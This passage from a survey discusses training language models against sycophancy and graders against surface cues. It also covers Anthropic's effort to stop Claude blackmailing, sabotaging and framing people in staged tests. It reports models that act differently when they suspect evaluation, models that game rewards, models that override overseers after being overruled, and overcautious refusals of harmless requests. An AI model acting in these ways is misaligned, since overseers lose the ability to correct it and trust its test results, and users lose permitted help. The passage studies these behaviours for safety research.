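### Training for the answer the model would have given anyway

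*Consistency training* doesn't require a developer to know the right answers. The model first answers a clean prompt with no opinion in it. The developer then adds a cue, such as "I think the answer is B", and trains the model to give its original answer to the altered prompt. If y is the answer to the clean prompt, the training minimises

−log P(y | prompt with the cue).

The developer would ask the model what 17 times 6 is, record its answer, and train it to give the same answer when the mathematics teacher says the product is 112.

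The method deals with the filter's problem differently. The target is always an answer the model can produce by itself, so every prompt teaches the model to ignore the cue. But the model's own mistakes can also become targets, as in training for consistency across paraphrases. A model that wrongly answers 112 by itself learns to keep giving that answer, even when the user is right.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, measured how far this kind of training carries over to other cues. They assembled nine biases that can distort a model's written reasoning, across seven question-answering tasks. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to resist one bias and tested it on tasks and biases left out of the training. Biased reasoning fell by 86% on new tasks with the same bias, and by an average of 37% on other biases.

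If a bias had affected 40% of answers before training, these reductions would leave about 6% and 25%. A model that learned only to ignore one phrase would show no drop on the other biases, while one that learned to ignore every irrelevant suggestion should show about the same drop on all of them. The result lies between the two, closer to the first, but it is direct evidence that training against one cue can weaken the influence of others. Few of the sycophancy studies have tested this.

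Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied the method to newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They trained the models on questions from three datasets in which the user prefers a wrong answer, and tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The models chose the user's wrong answer less often, and their accuracy on unaltered MMLU questions did not fall. It rose slightly for two 27-billion-parameter models.

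They also tried a version that acts on the model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes as it reads. The training makes the activations for the altered prompt resemble those for the clean one, by minimising the average of

‖h(prompt with the cue) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

over the network's layers and over the final stretch of text that the two prompts share. Here h stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the original model. On sycophancy, this worked about as well as training on answers. In the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, it raised the share of responses that avoided the user's wrong answer from 49% to 64%. The two methods changed the model's internal processing in different ways.

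Using MMLU for the test kept the questions separate from the training data, but in both, the user suggests a wrong answer. A model that never chose the user's option would get a perfect score on avoiding sycophancy, and its accuracy on unaltered questions would not drop, because those contain no suggestion. The training discourages this rule only when the model's own answer matches the user's mistake. To rule out that the model learned this rule, the test would also need users who suggest the right answer.

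Including correct users would also show whether the model had started to ignore relevant information. Irpan and colleagues found little sign of this in their sycophancy experiments, but they note that their tests were not exhaustive and might have missed a loss of attention to detail.

### When models reject a correct user

Training against sycophancy can cause the opposite error, usually called *overcorrection*, in which a model rejects users who are right. Beigi and colleagues tested for this with 1,000 questions that a model had first answered wrongly. They added a suggestion in which the user names the right answer but says "I am not sure", and counted how often the model accepted it. The table shows these figures beside the same methods' accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer.

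| Llama 2 / Mistral / Qwen2.5 | Correct despite a mistaken user (%) | Accepts a correct suggestion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, told to reason step by step | 4 / 9 / 8 | 75 / 61 / 73 |
| Fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy data | 20 / 24 / 22 | 35 / 27 / 47 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 28 / 31 / 37 | 48 / 36 / 50 |
| SMART | 48 / 43 / 50 | 72 / 65 / 80 |

The untrained models accepted most correct suggestions but were rarely right when the user was mistaken. Fine-tuning on anti-sycophancy data made the models resist some mistakes but also reject more than half of the correct suggestions. SMART did well on both correct and mistaken suggestions, so models can resist mistakes and still accept good corrections.

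Beigi and colleagues attribute the anti-sycophancy data to Wei and colleagues, but say it was designed to promote disagreement with incorrect prompts. In Wei and colleagues' original data, the user was right about half the time. If the version in this test contained mostly mistaken users, the rejections may reflect only a habit of disagreeing, which training on balanced data would have penalised.

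Balanced data would not necessarily solve the problem, though. A model that had fully learned to ignore opinions would repeat its first answer whatever the user suggested. This test includes only questions that the model first got wrong, so the model would reject all the correct suggestions too. On these questions, the habit of disregarding users that balanced data can teach looks the same as the habit of contradicting them that one-sided data can teach.

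A similar problem arose when Irpan and colleagues trained models to resist jailbreaks, which disguise harmful requests, for example as role-play. All their training prompts called for a refusal. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers cut the success rate of attacks on one test from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused substantially more harmless requests that looked harmful. Averaged across their tests, 5.7% of attacks succeeded after this training, and the model answered 75.5% of the harmless requests. After training on activations instead, 38.1% of attacks succeeded, and the model answered 88.3% of the harmless requests. The researchers expect that adding harmless requests that look harmful to the training data would reduce the unnecessary refusals.

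### When the user's opinion is evidence

Overcorrection raises the question of whether a model should ignore the user's opinion. In Wei and colleagues' data, every user is a professor with a PhD in linguistics, and the prompt presents every claim as being about linguistics. These professors are wrong half the time. A model that took this data literally would learn that an expert's opinion about her own field is no help in judging whether a claim is true.

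Training never penalizes the model for ignoring the professors, because the filter has removed the claims that the model misjudged. For the same reason, the training data contains no examples of what to do when the model doesn't know the answer and the user might. Beigi and colleagues tested a version of that situation, in which the models had started with wrong answers.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that agreeing with a mistaken user is one form of revising an answer in response to new information, which is generally useful. On this view, the model's mistake is giving an unsupported opinion too much weight. They tested two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly, adding a claim that supported a wrong answer and varying who made it.

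The models adopted false claims from other sources as well as from the user. An apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, influenced them far more than the user did. They followed a source more often when the prompt described it as more accurate in the past. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer switched to the source's answer more often than to the user's.

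Shapira and colleagues told the models that only an independent grader would see their responses, and the user's claim still influenced them about as much as before. Models that agreed mainly to please the user should have agreed less when the user couldn't see the answer, so this result supports the researchers' view that the models treat an opinion as evidence. However, the models followed an unsupported claim somewhat more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

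Models that resisted users also tended to resist reliable sources. On half the questions in this comparison, the model had first answered wrongly and the added claim supported the correct answer. Opus 5 adopted the claim 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% of the time when it came from a source described as trustworthy. For Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. A test of sycophancy alone would make Opus 5 look much better than Sonnet 5, even though Opus 5 also ignored most of the reliable corrections.

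System prompts that warned models against deferring to the user made them less likely to adopt the user's position, but also less likely to adopt a reliable source's, even though the prompts mentioned only the user. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 across four models. Methods that changed the internals of smaller open models had similar effects. None of these methods was counterexample training, so the results don't show that such training must have the same side effect. A developer can check for it by testing a trained model with reliable sources as well as with mistaken users.

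This argument also makes overcorrection harder to measure. Shapira and colleagues hold that a change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is right. By that standard, a model has not clearly made a mistake when it rejects a correct suggestion that was offered hesitantly and without reasons. Rejecting a correction from a source with a strong record is more clearly a mistake.

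The Bayes' rule calculation described earlier implies that a reliable source's endorsement should barely change the belief of a model that is sure a sum is false, but could settle an obscure historical claim that the model can't judge. To train this behaviour, a developer could state how reliable each source is and make its opinions correct at that rate in the training data. Some of the claims would have to be ones that the model can't judge by itself, which Wei and colleagues filtered out. For ordinary users, the developer would also have to decide how much weight to give to a confident tone or a claim of expertise. Shapira and colleagues leave that open because it depends on the model's role and the stakes.

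## Graders trained on counterexamples

Training a model on verdicts requires a right answer for every prompt, but most chatbot requests, such as writing a cover letter, have no single right answer. Developers therefore train a *reward model*, or grader, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. They then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly.

### How a grader picks up cues

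A grader usually learns from pairs of responses in which a person preferred one to the other. Under the standard Bradley-Terry model, a grader r that gives scores r(x, y⁺) and r(x, y⁻) to the preferred and rejected responses to prompt x predicts the person's choice with probability

P(y⁺ preferred) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training minimises −log P. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred response leads by 2 points (P = 88%) and 2.13 if it trails by 2 points.

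The grader can lower this loss by using any feature that tends to differ between preferred and rejected responses. If people choose thorough answers and thorough answers are longer, the grader can learn to reward length. The chatbot then trains on the grader's scores, and if padding, lists, flattery or a confident tone raises them, it learns to produce more of those features. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as *reward hacking*, in which scores rise while behaviour drifts away from what people wanted.

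### Five traits that graders overrate

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measures how much graders and people disagree about length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote a response to strengthen one trait, then rewrote the result to remove that trait. Comparing the two rewrites helps cancel out other changes that rewriting introduces. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait, and the paper compares their majority view with the choices of four graders trained on the same public preference data.

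The graders disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Across the five traits, the average correlation between having a trait and being preferred was +0.36 for a strong grader and −0.12 for people. In a sample of the training data, when only one response used a list, people had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time, so even a slight imbalance in the data may have been enough to produce a strong preference.

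To correct this, the researchers had GPT-4o add the trait to the rejected response in training pairs where neither response had it. They fine-tuned the graders on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each trait. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Trait | Choosing the version with the trait | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
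| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

The graders chose all five traits less often, but only for vagueness and jargon did they clearly move closer to people. Before the training, they had already chosen flattering responses less often than people did, and lists about as often, so the training pushed them too far. (With flattery, a developer may want that, since people chose the flattering version about half the time.)

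The design of the data makes such overshooting likely. The added trait appears only in rejected responses, like the cue-only counterexamples in the number task, so a grader can fit the new pairs by penalising the trait. For vagueness, length and flattery, the researchers added nothing to balance this. For lists and jargon, they mixed the 750 edited pairs with 250 ordinary ones, in which the better response could have the trait.

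The researchers used the same kind of rewriting instructions for the training pairs and the test pairs, so the test doesn't show whether the correction carries over to other ways of being vague or wordy. They also don't report whether training against one trait affected the others. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of graders, stayed about the same, so the training did no broad harm but didn't make the graders better judges of quality in general.

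### Pairs that should tie

A developer who wants a grader to ignore a trait can train it on ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in that trait. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose these ties. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate grader. The chatbot's implied score for a response depends on how much more probable the response has become since training began.

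If m is the difference between the two implied scores, the loss on a tie is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

This loss is lowest when m, the difference between the two responses' scores, is 0, and training pushes m towards zero with a strength proportional to tanh(m/2). A tie therefore has no training effect on a model that already scores both responses equally. Moya and colleagues first trained a model on ordinary pairs, then selected the ties on which its scores differed most.

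They tested this on a small Llama model with two artificial tasks. In one, the model recommends one of two hotels. The right choice depends mainly on price, distance and star rating, but seven other details, such as the building's age, also correlate with the better hotel in the training data. To make a tie, the researchers copied the better hotel's profile and replaced those seven details. In the other task, the safer response usually has more emojis, and the researchers made ties by removing them.

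The test reversed the link between these cues and the right choice. After training with 500 selected ties, the model chose correctly 92.1% of the time in the hotel task and 68.4% in the emoji task, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% for 500 ties chosen at random. Selecting ties therefore reduces the amount of data needed. But the ties altered the same cues whose link the test reversed, and the researchers did not test other cues or run an independent benchmark. They also do not establish how to build reliable ties from natural responses, where editing the style can easily change the quality.

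### Edits as a measuring device

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this difficulty by using edits to decide how much each original pair should count. It edits the preferred response in each pair using fixed rules that remove headings and bullet points, shorten repetitive text and tone down confident or flattering phrases. In mathematics and code, the edits must keep every number.

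During training, the method compares the preferred response's lead over the rejected one before and after each edit. If m is the original lead and m′ the lead after an edit, the pair's sensitivity s is the average of |m − m′| over its edits, plus a penalty for edits that reverse the preference. The pair then gets the weight

w = max(0.1, 1 − s).

For example, if removing the headings cuts a lead from 1.2 to 0.6, s is 0.6 and the pair gets 0.4 times the normal weight. The grader therefore learns less from pairs where its current preference depends on presentation.

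The researchers tested two graders, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on RM-Bench. On hard items, where presentation favours the worse response, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the smaller grader and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the larger. Guessing gives 50%, so the smaller grader only rose to chance. On easy items, where presentation favours the better response, both still scored above 90%. The gap between easy and hard items shrank from 50 to 41 points for the smaller grader and from about 41 to 36 for the larger, so presentation still had a large effect on both.

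Scores on two general benchmarks also improved, by 2.3 and 2.6 points for the smaller grader but only 0.6 and 0.1 for the larger. The smaller grader averaged 74.9 over the three benchmarks, compared with 71.9 after ordinary training. When the researchers also trained it on the edited pairs, its average fell to 74.4 or 73.8, depending on how much weight those pairs had. The edits were therefore more useful in this experiment for finding unreliable pairs than as extra training examples.

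### From paraphrases to other kinds of rewriting

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) provides the best test of whether such training generalises. It alters RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. The alterations range from natural ones, such as paraphrases and typos, to artificial ones, such as adding a row of quotation marks or putting the comment "# bad" after every line of code.

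In RewardBench's mathematics items, the correct solution always puts the final answer in a box and the incorrect one always puts it under a heading, so a grader can pick the correct one by format alone. When the researchers swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%. A high score on the original items is therefore weak evidence that a grader checks the mathematics.

Wu and colleagues then trained a grader to give a response y and its paraphrase ỹ similar scores. If s is the score that people gave the response, the training minimises

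(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²,

with α = 10. A language model wrote all the paraphrases. The table compares this grader with an ordinary one on the four parts of the benchmark.

| Ordinary → paraphrase-trained | Accuracy, original items (%) | Accuracy, altered items (%) | Drop on paraphrases (points) | Drop on other alterations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 | 5.0 → 1.4 | 15.9 → 8.3 |
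| Difficult chat | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 | 6.6 → 6.4 | 17.1 → 8.9 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 | 11.8 → 3.9 | 9.1 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 | 4.9 → 5.5 | 21.9 → 16.6 |

The last column is good evidence of transfer, since the grader had trained only on paraphrases and became steadier under very different alterations. But part of each improvement comes from lower accuracy on the original items, which narrows the gap between original and altered scores. This accounts for about half the improvement on difficult chat and all of it on safety, where accuracy on the altered items fell too. Wu and colleagues note that the training data contained no explicit safety examples. They argue that accuracy on altered items is the better guide to quality because the original scores may reflect overfitting. By that measure, the grader improved by 3 to 4 points on the three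 parts other than safety.

On difficult chat and reasoning, the grader became more consistent under other alterations but barely changed on paraphrases, the only alteration it was trained on. This would be surprising if it had learned to recognise equal meaning and applied that skill to the other alterations. Training may instead have made its scores less sensitive to changes in the text generally, which could also explain some of the lost accuracy.

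The paraphrase-trained grader was also more useful for choosing responses. Each grader picked the best of 64 responses, and these picks were either judged directly or used for further training. A language model acting as judge preferred that grader's results in up to 59% of comparisons.

### Cues that nobody listed

Most of these methods need a developer to name the cue, but a chatbot in training may find one that nobody thought of. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe what a grader rewards. To check a description, they added the behaviour it described to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. They used descriptions that predicted both changes in score as examples for further training.

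For one 7-billion-parameter grader, this revealed six suspicious preferences, including padding, repeating the user's details, and assertive wording such as "You should expect" in place of "You can expect". The researchers then made counterexamples by adding these behaviours to rejected responses, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues had. They also trained each grader on an equal amount of ordinary preference data, a control that many studies of counterexamples lack.

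| Score: untrained / ordinary data / counterexamples | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork V2 | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

The first two benchmarks test resistance to cues, and the third tests general judgement. On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced 60 to 70% of the gain. On JudgeBiasBench, the counterexamples produced most of the gain for the first two graders. These graders became harder to mislead, but their general judgement scores changed by less than 2 points.

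*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) edits the quality of a response rather than its surface cues. A language model lists what matters for a question, such as factuality or relevance, then writes a version of the response that is better or worse in one of those respects. To discourage reliance on cues, the method also pairs two responses with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither response answers that question, so neither should score higher for polish or length. This training raised the grader's average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with the largest gains in safety and reasoning, and made it more robust on reWordBench.

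Of these methods, this one comes closest to teaching the target feature directly. As with human editors, though, if the language model makes responses less factual in a recognisable way, the grader can learn to detect the editing. The researchers acknowledge that their edits may change other properties along with the intended one.

Yang and colleagues train a grader without constructed pairs. They split its internal representation of a response into two parts and calculate the score from the first. A separate predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the second part, and training removes from that part whatever helps the predictor. They report that the grader became less sensitive to length and flattery. But the method sorts information by how well it predicts people's choices, so a cue that predicts them well could end up in the part that sets the score.

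### Matched prompts with an unchanged grader

Demir and colleagues at Meta left the grader as it was and changed how the chatbot learned from it. They first had the grader score identical responses to prompts that differed only in race or gender. It gave the higher score with the white version of the prompt 69.0% of the time and with the male version 73.8% of the time.

Scoring every response to one prompt higher by the same amount does no harm, because the reinforcement learning method compares responses only with others to the same prompt. But the grader also gave a small bonus to responses that the chatbot had written for the group named in the prompt, which rewards tailoring answers to the group. Ordinary training with this grader made a 4-billion-parameter model more helpful, but it also made the model's answers to the two groups differ more, so a grader's bias can reach the model it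 trains.

To counter this, the researchers had to compare answers to two different prompts, and Bradley-Terry scores have no common scale across prompts. So they took the answers to the male prompt, swapped the gendered words, and scored them under the female prompt together with the answers written for it. With x and x′ as the two prompts, y and y′ as answers to them, and τ as the word swap, the training minimises

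½ (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½ (E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²,

where E is the average over sampled answers. The training leaves the model free to word its answers differently, provided they score equally well on average. Three language models acting as judges rated this method best for even-handedness, although it only slowed the growth of bias.

A further experiment added training prompts where the difference should matter, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers. The researchers applied the new objective only to prompts where the difference should not matter. On requests where it should, the judges' ratings of the answers stayed close to their starting level, while ordinary training lowered them. But on multiple-choice questions that call for different treatment, the model got fewer right than it did after ordinary training. A gap between groups in yes-or-no decisions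 also grew as large as it did under ordinary training. The multiple-choice results suggest that the model lost some ability to tell when a difference matters, although its written answers stayed responsive.

### Whether a corrected grader checks facts

Suppose a grader scores four replies to the mathematics teacher who believes that 17 times 6 is 112. Two replies say 102 and two say 112, and one reply in each pair opens with a compliment. A grader that ignores compliments gives both replies in a pair the same score. It could still give all four the same score, or score the 112 replies higher because they sound more confident.

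None of these studies reports testing graders on types of false claims absent from the training data. In the nearest result, from He and colleagues, counterexamples raised accuracy on RewardHackBench items involving broken reasoning from 77.1% to 81.4% for one grader and from 77.9% to 84.3% for another. Ordinary data helped much less, and the third grader did not improve. Better resistance to cues may therefore help some graders notice bad arguments, but that is different from knowing whether a date or a product is right.

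Human preferences also limit what this training can teach. If the people who chose between responses didn't check a date, their choices don't show which response had it right, and stopping the grader from relying on surface cues would not supply that information. A developer would need pairs in which someone has verified the facts and the true response is sometimes shorter, plainer or less agreeable.

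## What one developer found when training on test-like scenarios

Developers also use corrected examples to change how a model behaves. Anthropic found that some of its Claude models would blackmail people in staged tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes which training data stopped this and whether the improvement carried over to other situations. The work concerns conduct rather than factual claims, but the same question applies. Training a model to behave well in thousands of staged scenes may improve its behaviour in general, or only in similar scenes.

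### The staged dilemmas

In one test, Claude handles email at a fictional company. It reads that an executive called Kyle is about to have it wiped and is having an affair, so it could threaten to expose him. In a second test, it could sabotage a competing AI's research, and in a third, it could frame a user for a serious crime. The rates below are averaged over the three tests. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, misbehaved 22% of the time.

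Kutasov and colleagues blame a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of it was chats with a user, whereas in the tests the model acts alone and uses tools. They think the model then falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, partly from science fiction. In one version of the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour depended partly on the cue of its own name.

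### Refusals, reasons and advice

The researchers began with training data that closely resembled the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of new dilemmas, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats may lose the work to a rival system, and staff emails suggest sabotaging the rival. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI refused the unethical option. These are counterexamples to "do whatever serves the goal", a rule that gives the right answer in most ordinary work.

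They then tried two changes. First, they kept the same kind of dilemma but generated better responses by adding an instruction to the prompt, for example to think carefully about the role of AI and to oppose deception. They removed the instruction before training. These responses more often explained why the unethical option was wrong, which the earlier ones had tended to skip. Second, they replaced the dilemmas with conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical problem and asks for advice.

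| Data used to train Sonnet 4 | Amount (millions of tokens, or word pieces) | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, AI resists | 30 | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, AI resists and gives reasons | about 30 | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 | about 1% |

Training on 10,000 examples of resisting almost the same temptation removed less than a third of the misbehaviour. Choosing the transcripts with Anthropic's reward model worked even worse, because the reward model graded such scenes poorly. Adding reasons improved the results, and the number of examples doesn't explain the improvement, since the researchers got similar results when they cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts.

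One variation closely resembles the counterexamples in earlier sections. The researchers placed an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved responses and kept it there during training. Such an instruction is normally a cue for misbehaviour, because it makes misbehaviour more likely, but here the responses contradicted it. Training on these examples lowered the misbehaviour rate further.

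The advice conversations look nothing like the tests. In one, a security specialist for a power grid wants automated defences to act on a larger part of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and suggests speeding up the approval process instead. Nobody threatens to shut the assistant down, and it has no tools to misuse. After training on this data, the model considered blackmailing Kyle, rejected the idea as manipulative, and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate company decision. Models that chose blackmail had often called it a grey area and said their goal justified it.

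### Results outside the tests

The two best datasets both brought the misbehaviour rate on the three tests down to about 1%, so those tests can't distinguish between them. Kutasov and colleagues therefore also used an automated audit, in which one model puts another through a wide range of situations and a judge scores the second model's behaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on these held-out measures. The model trained on advice had the best overall score, even though the largest set of dilemmas was about 28 times the size of its dataset.

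Anthropic had meanwhile released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that the model took a deceptive action only twice in about 52,000 test prompts. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations very different from those dilemmas, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the two Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on the dilemmas.

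The comparison between released models is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment because Anthropic changed other training data, environments and rewards between Sonnet 4.5 and the later models. The dilemmas may account for little of the difference. Sonnet 4.5 also did better than earlier Claude models on every measure of harmful autonomous action in the company's audit, so training on the dilemmas didn't prevent general improvement, though other changes may have produced it.

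Other data that did not resemble the tests also helped. The researchers trained a model on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, and on stories about well-behaved AIs. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The effect of this kind of training survived later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of unused tools and more varied system prompts to ordinary chat training also slightly improved test results. This supports the finding from language inference that variety in the data matters.

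### Resemblance or quality of answers

The advice data had better answers as well as looking less like the test, so the result doesn't show that training data should look as little like the test as possible. Claude drafted each reply under an instruction to follow the constitution, then reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit it more closely. Without that rewrite, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely below the untrained model's 22%. Leaving out an earlier step, which improved the users' questions, raised the rate only to 2%.

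Training on scenes unlike the test was therefore not enough to produce the improvement. Unrewritten advice did no better than plain refusals in test-like scenes (15%), and much worse than test-like scenes with good reasons (3%). An added instruction had improved both the advice and the reasoned answers, and neither had been rewritten. The gap between them suggests that unfamiliar scenes require better explanations in the training data, though the dilemmas also supplied about ten times as much text.

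The audit result has the same weakness, because it compares rewritten advice with dilemmas whose answers were not rewritten. To isolate the effect of resemblance, the researchers would need to train one model on dilemmas with answers rewritten in the same way, train another on the same amount of advice, and audit both. Until then, the evidence that explanations matter is stronger than the evidence that resemblance does harm.

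The advice was still related to the tests. The researchers generated it from a description of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance one's own interests. In most of the conversations, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight. The advice kept the target feature, whether a goal justifies the means, but differed from the tests in nearly every other way. For the mathematics teacher, the equivalent would be to train a model to explain to other users how to check a colleague's figures, then test whether the model corrects her.

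The 1% figure may also overstate the improvement, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their datasets and looked at the test scores each time. If a developer picks the best of many datasets by its score on a test, some of the apparent improvement will be luck or specific to that test, even when the training data contains no test-like scenes. This is another reason the audit is a better guide.

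Anthropic is also assessing its own models here. It wrote the constitution, the training data and the tests, and used Claude to write and revise the answers. It has an interest in showing that its current methods work. But it also reported that refusals worked poorly, which reflects badly on a method it had used in released models. Kutasov and colleagues say that most of their experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and that developers with different base models might get different results.

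### How training on a test's format spoils the test

A developer learns something from a test only if a model with the fault would probably fail it. Suppose the developer thinks training is equally likely to have fixed a model's behaviour in general or only in scenes like those in the training data. On an unfamiliar test, a model with the general fix might pass 95% of the time and a model with the narrow fix 20%. By Bayes' rule, a pass then raises the probability of a general fix from 50% to 83%. If the test looks like the training data, both models would pass 95% of the time, and the probability would stay at 50%.

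Even if training on test-like scenarios did fix the model, the developer can no longer tell from the test score. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. In paraphrase training, developers can avoid this problem by testing on held-out formats, but three families of blackmail, sabotage and framing scenes offer much less room for that. Kutasov and colleagues still think it is sensible to train directly on a narrow fault, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak, where the test covers most of what the developer wants to fix.

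### When models suspect a test

Training on staged scenes could also teach a model to recognise staging. It might then behave well only when a situation looks like a test, much like the rule that judges claims only in the training template. This is a concern because the original study, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, reports that Claude misbehaved less when it said it was in a test than when it said the situation was real.

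Outside testers found signs of such suspicion in Sonnet 4.5. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found unprompted mentions of possible testing in 16.6% of cases, against 3.5% for Sonnet 4. But when AISI asked Sonnet 4.5 directly to tell tests from real use, it did no better than earlier models, so it may have become more likely to mention its suspicion without getting better at recognizing tests. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, counted clear references to testing in 58% of cases, against 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo could not rule out that suspicion partly explained Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception.

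Anthropic searched the later stages of training and found similar remarks, largely in environments that posed high-stakes ethical dilemmas. The company did not show that those environments caused the suspicion, but a model would have had the most practice at noticing staged choices there. Claude Haiku 4.5, the other released model trained on the dilemmas, also often said it was in a test. Anthropic gave this as its reason for withholding the full results, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The suite consisted of many variants of three scenes, and the company did not trust them to represent real emergencies.

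Researchers at Anthropic then suppressed the internal signals linked to recognising a test. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model misbehaved more in some cases but still behaved at least as well as its predecessors. Recognising tests therefore explains part of its good scores, but probably not all of them.

Teaching a model principles doesn't necessarily prevent this. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini learned to reason about written rules against scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Scheming fell about thirtyfold, but the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* reports that the models also became more aware of their situation during training.

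Models now often suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's own audits, a judge linked the model's awareness of testing to a choice it made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models.

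These figures don't show how much the suspicion changes behaviour. A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured that more directly. Adding one line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used one artificial task, but only that line changed, so the drop can't come from a difference in the task itself.

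### Later models in new scenes

A new test can measure some of what a spoiled test no longer can. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) built new scenarios and ran them on models from several companies. In one, the model is helping to run an AI research project and has objected to an experiment, but the project leader has overruled it and the experiment is about to start.

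None of the five Claude models tested secretly sabotaged the experiment in 20 runs each. But Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 runs and Opus 4.5 in 8, and both told the team each time. Opus 4.7 interfered in only 2. The Claude models rarely said they suspected a test, though they may have suspected one silently. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario against Opus 4.5 in particular, so the rates are not a fair ranking. Still, models that Kutasov and colleagues report as scoring well on the old tests sometimes overrode the people in charge in a new one.

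In AISI's own scenarios, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. AISI could not rule out that they behaved well because they recognised that they were being evaluated. When sabotage was already in progress, Mythos Preview continued it at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6, so good behaviour on a fresh task did not guarantee that a model would stop existing wrongdoing.

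## What changes inside the model

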